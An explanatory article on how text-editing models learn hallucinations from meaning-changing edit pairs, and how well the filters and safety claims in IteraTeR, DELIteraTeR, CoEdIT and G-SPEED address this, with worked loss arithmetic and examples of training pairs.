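# Filtering out meaning-changing edits from the training data of text-editing models

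## How editing models learn from pairs of original and revised text

A text-editing model is a language model that revises a piece of writing, to correct its grammar or simplify its wording, for example. Developers usually start with a general language model and train it further on examples of human revision. In many of these examples, the person revising changed the meaning of the text, for instance by adding a date, dropping a qualification or updating a number. Some developers remove such examples before training, and argue that the resulting model will invent less and produce less harmful text. Judging that argument requires knowing what the examples look like and what a model learns from them.

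### Where edit pairs come from

Text-editing models learn from edit pairs, each made up of a source text and its revised version, often with an instruction such as "fix the grammar" in front. *The BEA-2019 Shared Task on Grammatical Error Correction* (Bryant, Felice and colleagues) gives a typical pair, in which "Travel by bus is exspensive , bored and annoying" becomes "Travelling by bus is expensive , boring and annoying". *Making Revisions Understandable* (Lan, Zhang and Dragut, 2026), a survey of research on why people edit, gives an example in which someone inserts "in 1949" into "She died from an illness". In training data, both pairs have exactly the same form, although the bus correction alters only wording and the insertion changes the meaning by adding information.

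Corrected learner essays should mostly supply pairs like the bus sentence, because an annotator who is fixing someone's English has little reason to add facts. Many of these essays come from Write & Improve, a website where, according to the University of Cambridge's *Building Educational Applications 2019 Shared Task*, students around the world submit letters, stories and essays, and annotators mark up some of them by hand. Simplified news stories, by contrast, leave things out on purpose and may explain a term that the original left unexplained. *Evaluating Factuality in Text Simplification* (Devaraj, Sheffield and colleagues, 2022) describes Newsela, a collection of news stories that professionals have rewritten at four reading levels and that yields 96,000 sentence pairs.

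Revision histories are a much larger supply; Lan and colleagues list one Wikipedia collection with 43 million sentence pairs. For *Understanding Iterative Revision from Human-Written Text*, Du, Raheja and colleagues (2022) sorted the saved versions of Wikipedia articles, arXiv abstracts and Wikinews stories by date and paired each version with the next. A person or program then has to match the old sentences to their revised versions. Jiang, Xu and Stevens (2022) did this for 751 papers from arXiv, a preprint server where more than 600,000 papers exist in several versions. They matched paragraphs by word overlap, then paid crowd workers to match the sentences inside. Between consecutive versions, 17,755 sentences had a single reworded counterpart, while 25,229 were new. A dataset of paragraph pairs includes new sentences, but a dataset of sentence pairs omits them because they have no earlier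 counterpart.

Even matched sentences mix edits to the language with changes to the content. Two annotators working for Jiang and colleagues labelled the purpose of 2,122 edits. They found that 28.8% updated the scientific content, slightly more than the 25.4% that fixed grammar or typos. Another 11.5% made a description more accurate or specific. These count as language improvements in the labelling scheme, though the example given changes "quantum information processing" to "quantum information communication", which is a different subject. Du and colleagues illustrate a change of meaning with a sentence in which a reported accuracy of 78% becomes 83%. Skill with English alone could not produce the new figure, which presumably came from a new result.

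A single sentence can contain both a harmless rewording and an edit that changes the meaning. In one abstract that Du and colleagues trace through its versions, a revision replaces "process" with "approach" and, a few words later, adds that the method has so far been applied to Brazilian Portuguese. A filter that discards the whole pair loses the rewording along with the new fact. Removing only the addition can easily leave an ungrammatical sentence for the model to imitate, as Filippova (2020) points out in *Controlled Hallucinations*.

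### How an unsupported addition teaches a model to add

Fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen dataset. The model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position in the revised text it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the source, the instruction and the part of the revision that comes before. The training program then computes a penalty, the log loss:

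loss = − Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the source with its instruction, and yₜ is the token at position t of the revised text. The program adjusts the model to lower the average penalty over all pairs. A model fine-tuned on grammar corrections therefore learns to copy nearly everything and change a few word endings, and one fine-tuned on Newsela learns to shorten text. The formula has no term for whether the source supports the token.

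For example, an editor who has seen the notice on a clinic's door might revise "The clinic on Mill Road will close." to "The clinic on Mill Road will close in March." The model receives only the source, which gives no reason to choose March over October, but the training program still raises the probability of "in March" because doing so lowers the penalty.

One such pair would have little effect. But suppose the dataset has 1,000 pairs about closures, editors added a month in 300 of them, and the twelve months appear equally often. The penalties here cover only what follows "close" and use natural logarithms. A model that almost never adds a month, giving each one a probability of 0.0001, incurs a penalty of about 9.2 on each of the 300 pairs, for a total of about 2,760. A model that adds a month 30% of the time, with each month equally likely, incurs about 3.7 on each of those pairs and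 0.36 on each of the other 700, for a total of about 1,360. Training therefore pushes the model towards adding months, because doing so roughly halves the total penalty.

When the trained model is given "The library will close." and the software samples from the model's probabilities, a month is added 30% of the time. The added month is correct only about one time in twelve, because the model has learned the editor's habit of adding a month but doesn't have the information from the notice on the door. If the software always picks the most probable continuation, the sentence stays unchanged, because stopping has a probability of 0.7. Additions would start once more than half of the training pairs had them. The damage therefore depends on how common the additions are in the training data and on how the software generates text.

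Kang and Hashimoto (2020) argue in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation* that training cannot leave any target with a probability near zero, however little the source supports it, because the penalty for doing so has no upper limit. In their example, from a dataset of news texts and headlines, the text announces a new Microsoft operating system and the headline adds "Thursday". They argue that a model that gives "Thursday" a high probability there must also invent dates elsewhere. They sorted 300 headlines by hand and found that 35% required facts absent from the text. These had an average loss of 34.3, against 20.5 for headlines that followed from the text, so about a third of the headlines produced nearly half of the total loss.

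The people who write such targets usually don't invent facts. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) examined 500 BBC articles with the one-sentence introductions that journalists had written for them. In 76.9% of the introductions, all three annotators marked at least one word that the article did not support. The unsupported material was often true background, such as the year of an election. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) calls this mismatch "source-reference divergence" and names it as the main way data cause hallucination. The headline and BBC figures are for summarization. Edit pairs probably stay closer to their sources, so the share of unsupported targets may well be lower, but the training objective is the same.

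Filippova's work on short biographies detects unsupported words by comparing two models, one trained on the targets alone and the other on sources and targets together. For example, a source table lists a person's profession as writer but gives no nationality, and the target contains "a french writer". After "a", the model with the source assigns high probability to "writer". The model without the source can only use patterns common to biographies, and it assigns "french" a higher probability than the other model does. If a word is harder to predict with the source than without it, the word probably did not come from the source.

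Fine-tuning can also cause errors when no source text is involved. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, found that models trained on new facts got some questions wrong that they had previously answered correctly, mainly because the new facts interfered with stored facts about similar things.

### Faithful to the source, or true of the world

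An output is faithful if it agrees with the source text, whether or not the source is true, and factual if it agrees with the world. For an editing model, a hallucination is content that the source does not support, so even a true addition can count as one. Usage varies, and *HalluLens* (2025), a set of tests for language models, does not count a statement as a hallucination if any part of the training data supports it.

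*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) formally distinguishes unfaithful answers from factually incorrect ones in question answering, where a dataset supplies a short reference answer. An answer is unfaithful if the reference doesn't support every claim in it. It is factually incorrect only if a claim contradicts the reference or a specific claim is untrue. A correct answer that adds a true detail missing from the reference is therefore unfaithful but factually correct. The same is true of the revised clinic sentence if the clinic did close in March.

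That definition of correctness depends on the reference being right, but a text that a user pastes into an editor may contain errors. *FaithBench* (2024), a collection of summaries for testing hallucination detectors, gives the example of a passage which states that water has a smell. Given that passage, "water is odorless" is true but still a hallucination. Similarly, suppose a user wants the grammar fixed in "Sydney is the capital of Australia and it have five million people." Changing "have" to "has" gives a sentence that is faithful but false. Also changing Sydney to Canberra corrects the capital but makes the population wrong by a factor of about ten. Most people who asked for a grammar check would want the faithful version, perhaps with a warning. Filtering out meaning-changing edits is meant to improve faithfulness and doesn't address errors already in the source.

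### Insertion, deletion and substitution

An edit can lose the original meaning by adding information, by dropping it, or by swapping one piece for another. Devaraj and colleagues made up an example of each:

- Insertion: a sentence about a trip that the writer took last week gains the words "to Alaska".
- Deletion: "Yesterday I bought a bagel" becomes "I bought it".
- Substitution: a shelter with 100 cats and 200 dogs becomes a shelter with 200 cats and 200 dogs.

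Insertion lowers precision, the fraction of the revised content that also appears in the source, and deletion lowers recall, the fraction of the source content that survives. Neither is always a mistake. A simplified article for a lay reader may need a definition that the original lacked, and it is hard to shorten an article without losing some content. A filter that rejected every deletion would therefore discard much of the useful simplification data.

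### Entailment in both directions

Developers can find such changes automatically with an entailment model, a classifier that estimates whether one text follows from another. Researchers call this task natural language inference (NLI). For example, "All 12 patients improved" entails "patients improved", because if the first is true, the second must be too. The reverse isn't true, because there could have been a different number of patients, or only some of them could have improved.

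The test is useful because entailment is asymmetric, so checking both directions shows whether the revision added information (the source does not entail the revision) or lost information (the revision does not entail the source).

| Change | Does the source entail the revision? | Does the revision entail the source? |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording only | Yes | Yes |
| Insertion (the trip to Alaska) | No | Yes |
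| Deletion (the bagel) | Yes | No |
| Substitution (the cats) | No | No |

A filter that checks only whether the source entails the revision is easy to satisfy. Maynez and colleagues note that a document always entails its own first sentence, so an edit that deleted everything else would pass.

The table describes changes in information, which do not always match changes in words. Changing "the drug may help" to "the drug helps" deletes a word but makes a stronger claim. The source does not entail the revision, so the deletion counts as an addition. Negation can have the opposite effect. "No patients improved" entails "no elderly patients improved", so inserting "elderly" counts as a loss. In both cases the test gives the more useful answer, since readers care about what the sentence commits the writer to.

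The classifier returns a probability and the developer picks a cut-off, so there will be mistakes on both sides of it. In the study by Maynez and colleagues, entailment scores had a moderate rank correlation of 0.43 with human judgments of faithfulness, while scores based on word overlap did not get above 0.20. Even a better classifier could not tell a true addition from a false one, because entailment is relative to the text on the left-hand side, as Valjakka and colleagues point out. This hardly matters for a filter meant to ensure faithfulness, since it should catch both.

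### What filtering is supposed to achieve

The safety statement for CoEdIT, a family of editing models, claims that keeping meaning-changing edits out of the training data will make the model hallucinate less and produce less harmful text. The clinic example shows why the model might hallucinate less. If the pairs in which editors added months are removed, adding months no longer lowers the model's penalty. How much filtering reduces hallucination depends on how many additions the filter misses and how much the model tends to invent before fine-tuning.

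Filtering could at most prevent the harm that the model's own changes would have introduced. A model that has learned to add nothing will still correct the grammar of a threatening letter and leave the threat in place, and a faithful edit of a false medical claim is still false. A measured fall in hallucination would therefore not by itself show that harmful text had become rarer.

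## How the IteraTeR and DELIteraTeR datasets separate edits that change meaning

Two projects from 2022 show how difficult it is to find edits that change meaning. For IteraTeR, Du and colleagues labeled every edit in a large collection of revisions by its purpose, with one label for edits that change the meaning. Much the same team then built DELIteraTeR, a system that revises a text in several rounds. They found that many edits in IteraTeR altered the content, and tried to remove them by comparing the lengths and characters of the original and revised versions.

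### How people labelled the edits

IteraTeR contains 31,631 document revisions with 196,987 edits. Labelling every edit by hand would have been expensive, so Du and colleagues paid people to sort only the 4,018 edits in 559 of the revisions by intention.

| Intention | What the editor is doing | Edits | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Making the text more formal, concise or readable | 1,601 | 39.8% |
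| Fluency | Fixing grammatical errors | 942 | 23.4% |
| Meaning-changed | Updating or adding information | 896 | 22.3% |
| Coherence | Linking the parts of the text more logically | 393 | 9.8% |
| Style | Expressing a preference, for example about tone | 128 | 3.2% |
| Other | Nothing that fits the other labels | 58 | 1.4% |

The "meaning-changed" label covers edits that add information, but rarely those that remove it. Annotators first decided whether an edit added information that a reader could not infer from the original. If it did, they labeled it meaning-changed and considered no other label. The instructions told them to label the deletion of a sentence as "structural flow", which corresponds to coherence in the table. In terms of the entailment test, annotators checked whether the source entails the revision, but not whether the revision entails the source. *Intention-Adaptive LLM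 Fine-Tuning for Text Revision Generation* (Liu and Litman, 2026) gives counts for the same 4,018 edits. Of the 689 additions, 342 have the meaning-changed label, but only 11 of the 615 deletions do.

This is reasonable if the only worry is invented content, because a model doesn't learn to invent from deletions. But a model trained on deletions learns to remove content, and a user may not notice that a sentence is missing.

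Some additions also count as harmless. One example in the annotators' guidelines inserts "exclusively" before "focus" in a sentence about some researchers. This adds the claim that they focus on nothing else, but the guidelines classify it as a change of tone. Liu and Litman reproduce another edit from the dataset, labelled "style", that changes "biomedical specialties" to "medical specialties".

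The annotators often disagreed. Du and colleagues recruited 11 workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. To qualify, workers had to match the team's own labels more than 40% of the time in test runs. Three workers labelled each edit, and their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.36, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Linguists then relabelled the edits on which no two workers had agreed, and kappa rose to 0.50. Some rise was almost guaranteed, because the relabelled edits were the ones with no agreement at all. Kappa was still only 0.43 for Wikipedia, compared with 0.56 for Wikinews.

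### How many meaning changes the classifier misses

To label the other edits, Du and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a language model with 354 million parameters, on 3,254 of the hand-labelled ones. The model predicted one intention for each edit from the original and revised text. They tested it on 364 edits held out from training.

The classifier's precision on meaning-changing edits was 0.44, so annotators had given that label to fewer than half of the edits it flagged. Its recall was 0.69, so it found about two thirds of the edits that annotators had labelled as meaning-changing. Precision and recall were higher for fluency edits (0.74 and 0.86), which often fix a visible error.

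Suppose a developer uses this classifier to filter 1,000 edits, of which 223 change the meaning, as in the hand-labelled sample. With a recall of 0.69, the classifier catches about 154 of them and misses 69. With a precision of 0.44, those 154 are 44% of the edits it flags, so it flags about 350, including 196 that don't change the meaning.

| | Removed | Kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes the meaning | 154 | 69 | 223 |
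| Preserves the meaning | 196 | 581 | 777 |
| Total | 350 | 650 | 1,000 |

Of the 650 edits that remain, 69, or roughly one in ten, still change the meaning. The filter has halved the share of such edits, but it has also removed a quarter of the harmless ones. In the earlier example about closures, where editors added a month in 30% of the pairs, the same error rates would leave an added month in about 15% of the remaining pairs. A model trained on them would still add a month about half as often as before.

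This arithmetic assumes that the rates from the test apply to the other edits and that meaning changes are equally common there, but either assumption could be wrong. If the test edits had the same mix as the full sample, only about 81 of them changed the meaning, so the true recall could easily be ten percentage points higher or lower. The annotators' labels also contain mistakes, and some of the 196 "harmless" edits probably change the meaning. The estimate covers almost no deletions, because the annotators rarely labelled those as meaning changes.

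### Filtering by length and character similarity

Kim, Du and colleagues (2022) used IteraTeR to train DELIteraTeR in *Improving Iterative Text Revision by Learning Where to Edit*. They found many edits in which the new text had significantly different content. Often the writer had reorganised paragraphs while adding new material. In other cases, large amounts of text had appeared or disappeared. They filtered the edits by length ratio and character-level similarity, which removed nearly 40% of the dataset.

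The counts before and after the cut are for an enlarged version of IteraTeR, which shrank from about 443,000 edits to 272,000. All of these edits were labelled fluency, clarity, coherence or style, so the new filter seems to have been applied to edits already considered harmless. In the training portion, the cut removed 25% of the fluency edits and 36% of the clarity edits, but 66% of the coherence edits. This fits the labelling rule, since deleted sentences count as coherence edits and a length filter easily catches them.

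Kim and colleagues give neither formulas nor cut-offs for the two measures. The usual definitions are:

length ratio = length of the revision / length of the source

character similarity = 1 − edit distance / length of the longer text

Edit distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions or replacements that turns one text into another.

These measures can miss a change in meaning, as IteraTeR's own example shows. In the 56-character sentence "This method improves the model accuracy from 64% to 78%.", changing 78 to 83 replaces two characters and leaves the length the same. The length ratio is therefore 1 and the similarity is 1 − 2/56, or about 0.96, so the edit would pass any plausible threshold.

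Kim and colleagues added a collection of informal sentences and their formal versions to their training data. One legitimate edit in this collection changes "They wouldnt want u stepping in." to "They would not desire your interference." The length goes from 32 characters to 40, a ratio of 1.25. The edit distance is 21, so the similarity is 1 − 21/40, or about 0.48.

| Edit | Length ratio | Character similarity | New information? |
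|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy changes from 78% to 83% | 1.00 | 0.96 | Yes |
| "She went to the markt." gets its spelling fixed | 1.05 | 0.96 | No |
| The clinic on Mill Road will close "in March" | 1.26 | 0.80 | Yes |
| The formal rewrite about stepping in | 1.25 | 0.48 | No |

The invented accuracy figure scores slightly higher than the spelling correction (0.964 against 0.957), so a cut-off strict enough to remove the first would also remove the second. The length ratio doesn't help either, because it is almost the same for the clinic example and the formal rewrite. Small changes of fact are even harder to detect in longer passages. Changing 78 to 83 in a 560-character paragraph gives a similarity of 0.996.

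Kim and colleagues give the formal rewrite as an example from the datasets behind their augmented training data, so it may well have passed their filter. If it did, and if they measured similarity in roughly this way, their cut-off was below 0.48 and both meaning changes in the table would have passed easily.

The filter is good at removing bulk changes. A revision twice as long as its source cannot have a similarity above 0.5, since at least half of its characters are insertions. The filter therefore catches the added paragraphs that Kim and colleagues complained about, but not a new date, a changed number or a missing "not", which are the errors that a user of an editing model is least likely to spot. Catching those requires comparing content, which the developers of RewriteLM, a later family of rewriting models, attempted with an entailment model.

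The number of edits discarded also looks large compared with the problem. If one in ten edits still changed the meaning after the classifier was applied, and the new filter caught them all, then nearly three quarters of the edits it discarded were harmless by IteraTeR's definition. Alternatively, the classifier may have done much worse on the full collection than on its test set, or Kim and colleagues may have mostly removed deletions, which IteraTeR doesn't count as meaning changes. They don't report checking a sample of the discarded edits by hand, so it is hard to tell which explanation is right.

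### What the cut achieved

DELIteraTeR first uses a RoBERTa model to label each token with one of four edit intentions, or none, and puts tags around the spans that need editing. A Pegasus model then rewrites the text, guided by the tags, which mark where to edit and what kind of edit to make. The system repeats both steps until it finds nothing more to edit or reaches a maximum number of rounds.

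Kim and colleagues report that they had trouble training the first model on the original IteraTeR because noisy revisions made the model "degenerate". They don't explain the term or give scores for the failed model, but it would fit a model that assigns nearly every token the same label. The failure is some evidence that the original data were too noisy for the task. It doesn't show whether filtering alone would have solved the problem, because IteraTeR+, the dataset that did, was both filtered and expanded with grammar corrections, simplified articles, formal rewrites and pairs of sentences joined into one.

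These additions went through the same filter, but their counts don't show how much it removed. The coherence training data, for example, went from 4.49 million added sentences to 120,000. Most of these pairs differ by little more than a word such as "but", so a similarity filter could hardly have rejected 97% of them. Presumably the team also took a sample.

The main results use SARI, an automatic score from 0 to 100 that compares the words a model added, kept and deleted with those in reference edits. On the IteraTeR test set, the scores were:

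| System | Training data | Where the intention label goes | SARI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text left unedited | None | Nowhere | 29.88 |
| Older IteraTeR system | IteraTeR | In front of the sentence | 43.22 |
| DELIteraTeR | Filtered IteraTeR only | Around the words to edit | 62.54 |
| DELIteraTeR | Filtered IteraTeR and the added datasets | Around the words to edit | 64.09 |

The added datasets explain little of the improvement on this test set, because training on the filtered IteraTeR alone already gives 62.54. They help far more on other tasks, such as grammar correction, where adding them raised SARI from 61.49 to 73.95. But the jump from 43.22 to 62.54 on this test set reflects both the filter and the new tags, and the tags could account for much of it. In the examples that Kim and colleagues probed, the model changed only words inside the tags. Since SARI gives credit for keeping the right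 words, a model that leaves those words alone should score better even if its training data are no cleaner. Separating the two effects would require training a model with the new tags on unfiltered data, and the paper reports no such run.

The test sets went through the filter too, so their reference edits contain fewer large rewrites than the original ones did. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how the system would do on the texts that the filter removed. SARI also doesn't measure faithfulness directly, because a model scores higher for reproducing an editor's unsupported addition than for leaving it out.

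Human ratings should be more useful for judging whether revisions preserve meaning. Kim and colleagues had three linguists compare each revised text with its original for fluency, coherence, readability, meaning preservation and overall quality. A score of 3 means the revision was better, 1 means it was worse, and 2 means it was no better or the linguists did not agree. They report that DELIteraTeR beat both the older system and human editors on overall quality, but they make no such claim about meaning preservation. The scale is also an odd fit for meaning preservation, because a revision can't preserve the original's meaning better than the original does.

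There was probably little room to improve content preservation anyway. Du and colleagues had already compared a Pegasus model, trained on the full IteraTeR with its intention labels, with human editors on 30 documents. Evaluators preferred the model's content preservation for 5 documents and the human's for 4, and called the other 21 a tie. The comparison excluded documents with meaning-changing edits, which helps the human editors, so the model's result is fairly impressive. It suggests that a model can often preserve content without the character filter. But evaluators preferred the overall quality of the human version for 25 documents, so the model may have preserved content partly by editing cautiously.

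Two examples from Kim and colleagues show DELIteraTeR losing information despite the filtering. In one, the original news text reports that a treaty calls for a constitutional assembly to form in April and that Maoist rebels have signed a peace treaty. After three rounds of editing, the text no longer mentions that the rebels are Maoists. It also states that an assembly should form in April without attributing this to the treaty, so a reported agreement reads like the writer's own opinion. The older system kept both details.

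In the other example, a learner writes "I disagree about that" and then quotes a claim about young people. When Kim and colleagues put a coherence tag around everything after "I", the model deleted the claim and returned "I disagree." With a clarity tag, it corrected the sentence and kept the claim. IteraTeR's annotators were told to treat deleted sentences as structural changes, so the deletion is roughly what one would expect a model to learn from the dataset's coherence edits, even after the filter had removed two thirds of them.

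Kim and colleagues observed that repeated revision sometimes degraded a text by removing words, and that this happened more in models whose training data had many deletions that changed the meaning. This is a reason to filter by length. It is weaker support for the claim in their ethics statement that they "ignore any data points which lead to meaning-changing edits" and so reduce the chance of hallucination. If their filter let through changed figures and added dates, it did not catch every such edit.

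### How well classifiers recognise edit intentions now

Progress on IteraTeR's test set has been slow. Liu and Litman (2025), in *Efficient Layer-wise LLM Fine-tuning for Revision Intention Prediction*, trained several newer models on its hand-labelled edits. They report F1, a single score that is high only when precision and recall are both high. For meaning-changing edits, RoBERTa reached 54 out of 100, about the same as in 2022. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, about twenty times as many as RoBERTa, reached between 55 and 63.

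The labels may be as much of an obstacle as the models. Agreement between annotators had a kappa of 0.50, so even a very good classifier will often disagree with the majority vote, and 3,254 examples are few for learning the annotators' habits. In their 2026 survey, Lan and colleagues warn that automatic labelling is still sensitive to annotation guidelines and changes of domain. They add that many researchers still use hand-labelled data to train and check their classifiers. A developer who applied IteraTeR's classifier to emails, for example, would have to test it again.

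Liu and Litman's 2026 work is about generating revisions, so it doesn't update these classification scores, but it shows how hard it is to reproduce meaning-changing edits from the source alone. They gave a model the original sentence and the intention, and compared its revision with the human one. Averaged over three automatic measures, their method scored 74.7 for fluency but 45.5 for meaning changes, the lowest of the five intentions. In the example they discuss, the human editor added an implication of the findings, while the model made only a superficial change.

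Classifiers do better on other collections. *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (Šuppa and Kopčan, 2026) compared methods for sorting edits to scientific papers into five intention labels. A model fine-tuned for the task reached a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for each label) of 84.3. Jev, a model that chooses between given options without task-specific training, reached 66.7, and an older prompted language model reached 37.0. In an earlier experiment in *Re3* (2024), the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 had low recall on edits to facts and evidence, which are the most important ones for a filter to find.

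On tasks where Jev did worse than the specialised method, Šuppa and Kopčan most often blamed a labelling convention that isn't clear from the label's name. IteraTeR's treatment of deletions is an example. A model given only the label "meaning-changed" would reasonably flag a deleted sentence, which the test would count as a mistake.

*WikiSTAR* (Ehrlich, Barzilay and colleagues, 2026) avoids that problem by labelling added and removed scientific information separately. Its annotators agreed well, with an average pairwise kappa of 0.89, although they were labelling edits to whole sections of Wikipedia articles and used a different set of labels. GPT-5.4 had a macro-F1 of 0.82, against 0.91 for humans compared with one another. The model's recall was 0.92 for removed information but only 0.74 for new information, slightly above the 0.69 of the 2022 classifier. Its precision for new information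 was 0.88.

GPT-5.4's precision on the WikiSTAR test data needs adjusting before it is applied to the 1,000 edits in the earlier calculation, because new information was much more common in WikiSTAR (587 of 1,387 edits). If GPT-5.4 found the same share of meaning changes and wrongly flagged the same share of other edits, it would discard about 57 harmless edits, compared with 196 for the IteraTeR classifier. It would still miss 58 of the 223 meaning changes, compared with 69 before, and these would make up 7% of the remaining edits. A developer with data to spare could lower this figure by discarding every edit the classifier is unsure about, but the remaining edits would then probably be the simplest ones, and a model needs some harder edits to learn to rephrase.

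## How the CoEdIT developers turned a data filter into a safety argument

Grammarly and the University of Minnesota released CoEdIT, a family of text-editing models, in 2023. The user types an instruction such as "Fix the grammar" before a text, and the model returns an edited version. Several of the developers had worked on IteraTeR and DELIteraTeR, and they again tried to keep edits that change the meaning out of the training data. In their ethics statement, they argue that this makes the models less likely to hallucinate or produce harmful text. Developers of other editing models have since repeated the argument, in one case with a much stronger conclusion.

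### Sorting whole datasets by intention

In *CoEdIT*, Raheja, Kumar and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned FLAN-T5, a language model already trained to follow general instructions. They trained versions with 770 million, 3 billion and 11 billion parameters on about 82,000 edit pairs from public datasets, each preceded by an instruction.

| Edit intention | Task | Pairs | Datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | Correct the grammar | 20,000 | NUCLE, Lang-8, BEA-2019 |
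| Coherence | Join two sentences | 11,000 | DiscoFuse |
| Clarity | Simplify or clarify | 13,000 | Newsela, WikiAuto, WikiLarge, ParaBank, clarity edits from IteraTeR |
| Style | Paraphrase | 15,000 | ParaBank |
| Style | Make more formal | 12,000 | GYAFC |
| Style | Make more neutral | 11,000 | WNC |

The CoEdIT team wanted edits that neither add information nor update facts. This definition allows deletions, as IteraTeR's labelling rule mostly did. The team applied it by choosing datasets whose task seemed to fit, and the paper describes no check of individual pairs for changes in meaning. Of the datasets in the table, only IteraTeR has a label for edits that change the meaning. A Newsela pair, for example, counts as a clarity edit because of the dataset it comes from.

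The practice goes back to Kim and colleagues, who counted every correction in two collections of learner writing as a fluency edit. One of their examples shows that such corrections can change the meaning. A learner wrote that technology requires "knowledge about the research", and the corrector changed this to "knowledge to conduct the research", but someone can know a lot about a study without being able to run it.

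Raheja and colleagues then randomly sampled each dataset down to the size in the table, guided by four measures. Word retention is presumably the share of the source's words kept in the revision. The complexity ratio compares the two texts' difficulty, and the length ratio compares their lengths in characters. The fourth measure, also a ratio, compares the depths of their dependency trees, which a parser builds by linking each word to the word it depends on. Deeper trees usually mean more nested grammar.

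All four describe the form of an edit, so they can miss small factual changes, as DELIteraTeR's filter can. For example, when an editor adds "in March" to the sentence about the clinic, all seven original words remain, so word retention is perfect.

The team relaxed the rule for style edits. They reasoned that style is subjective and that changing it may require some change of meaning, so they asked only that the revision stay similar to the source and add no new facts. This exception covers the three style tasks, which supply 38,000 of the 82,000 training pairs (46%). Some of the instructions even ask for a change in content, such as "Remove unsourced opinions from this text" for the neutral-style task.

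### The premises behind the safety claims

In CoEdIT's two-sentence ethics statement, Raheja and colleagues write that because they mainly work on edits that don't change the meaning, they can "avoid many issues involving generating harmful text". They concede that style edits may still change the meaning slightly, and add that they try to reduce hallucination by restricting the model to editing tasks.

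These are separate claims, about hallucination and about harm. The argument about hallucination needs the following steps:

1. The training pairs mainly contain edits that add no information and change no facts.
2. A model fine-tuned on such pairs will make the same kind of edit to new texts.
3. A model that adds no information and changes no facts does not hallucinate.
4. The model will therefore hallucinate less.

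Raheja and colleagues state only the premise about the training pairs, but their conclusion also depends on the others. A model that adds and changes nothing does not hallucinate, almost by definition. Whether the model will copy the patterns in its training pairs is an empirical question. The log loss gives good reason to expect that it will, but FLAN-T5 had already learned from a great deal of other text. The restriction to editing tasks applies only to the training examples, so the finished model can still choose any word in its vocabulary.

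The argument about harm also depends on the doubtful premise that most of the harmful text an editing model might produce would be information it had added. Suppose a leaflet tells patients to take two tablets a day, or one if they have kidney disease, and a model asked to simplify it returns "Take two tablets a day." The model has added nothing, but the leaflet is now dangerous for patients with kidney disease. The source text can also be harmful already, as in the earlier example of a threatening letter.

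Kim and colleagues introduced the safety argument to this line of work with DELIteraTeR. The ethics section of IteraTeR, which Du and colleagues published earlier the same year, covers copyright, fair pay for annotators and effects on vulnerable groups, but makes no claim about what a trained model will write. Kim and colleagues wrote only of reducing "new and potentially harmful content", which a filter against additions could plausibly do. The CoEdIT statement is broader because it refers to harmful text in general, which also includes text that the user supplied or that a deletion made harmful.

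### How mEdIT weakened the argument and G-SPEED strengthened it

In *MEDIT*, Raheja, Alikaniotis and colleagues (2024) extended CoEdIT to seven languages, with more than 200,000 pairs for grammar correction, paraphrasing and simplification. Their ethics statement repeats most of CoEdIT's, but they give a different reason for expecting to avoid many problems with harmful text. The reason is now their focus on "text editing", with no mention of whether the edits preserve meaning. This argument is weaker because an edit that inserts a false date is also text editing.

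The CoEdIT developers then warn that the models may produce discriminatory, biased or false output, and that fine-tuning on editing datasets may teach them such patterns. This makes editing data a possible source of harm, although the developers had just presented their choice of such data as a protection. Both can be true, because a dataset with few added facts may still contain biased wording. But the two paragraphs give little help to a reader who wants to know how safe the model is, because the second takes back much of the reassurance in the first.

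By contrast, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023) repeat the CoEdIT sentence about harmful text almost word for word in the ethics statement of *G-SPEED*, which presents a small editing model (508 million parameters) from Soochow University. They then conclude that their work has "no possibility of generating harmful information in practical applications". This doesn't follow even if the premise is true, because a model that avoids many problems can still have some.

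G-SPEED's filter also gives little reason for such confidence. Zhang and colleagues collected revisions of English Wikipedia and the editors' comments on them, such as "Minor grammatical fix". A program converted the comments into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then sorted them into ten clusters of similar comments. The team kept the four clusters that seemed to be about fluency, readability, simplification and neutral wording, which contained about 504,000 revisions. They discarded clusters about updated information, citations and the like, and also excluded revisions that only changed a number or a time.

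This approach relies on editors to describe everything they did. If someone fixes a spelling mistake, adds a date and writes "typo" in the comment, the revision goes into the fluency cluster with the date included. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot handle revisions with more than one purpose. Some of the clusters they kept also look mixed. They describe the simplification cluster partly as "information removal", and a sample comment in the neutral-wording cluster begins "More accurate info", which suggests the editor changed a fact.

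G-SPEED first marks which words to keep, delete, replace or add to, and then fills each gap with at most four tokens. It therefore can't insert a whole invented paragraph in one place, as CoEdIT in principle could. But four tokens are enough to change a sentence's meaning, for example by adding "in March" or "not".

*Reviser* (2026), a more recent project that also trains small editing models, draws nearly the opposite conclusion about safety. Its ethics section warns that an editing model can make small, targeted changes to a text's meaning or attribution, and recommends tracking where edits come from. The warning fits the data CoEdIT and G-SPEED learned from, because the developers' own examples include such changes.

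### What the published training pairs do to meaning

The premise about the training pairs is the easiest to check because the CoEdIT and G-SPEED papers both print examples. CoEdIT-Composite, a larger version of CoEdIT's training set, has about 90,000 pairs. Some of its instructions combine two or three tasks, such as making a sentence simpler and more formal.

| Training set and task | Source | Revision | What changed |
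|---|---|---|---|
| CoEdIT, more neutral | "exposé on nutrition studies" | "statements on nutrition studies" | The authors no longer reveal anything |
| CoEdIT, simpler | "what forecasters consider a hurricane's most treacherous aspect" | "considered a hurricane's most dangerous aspect" | The reader no longer learns whose view it is |
| CoEdIT-Composite, formal paraphrase | "writers dont think about what they will write" | "Some writers can write freely" | A claim about writers in general covers only some of them |
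| CoEdIT-Composite, correct, paraphrase and simplify | "may suffer from physical and mental depreciation" | "may suffer" | What people suffer from is gone |
| G-SPEED, more readable | "approx. 53 minutes" | "about one hour" | The journey takes seven minutes longer |
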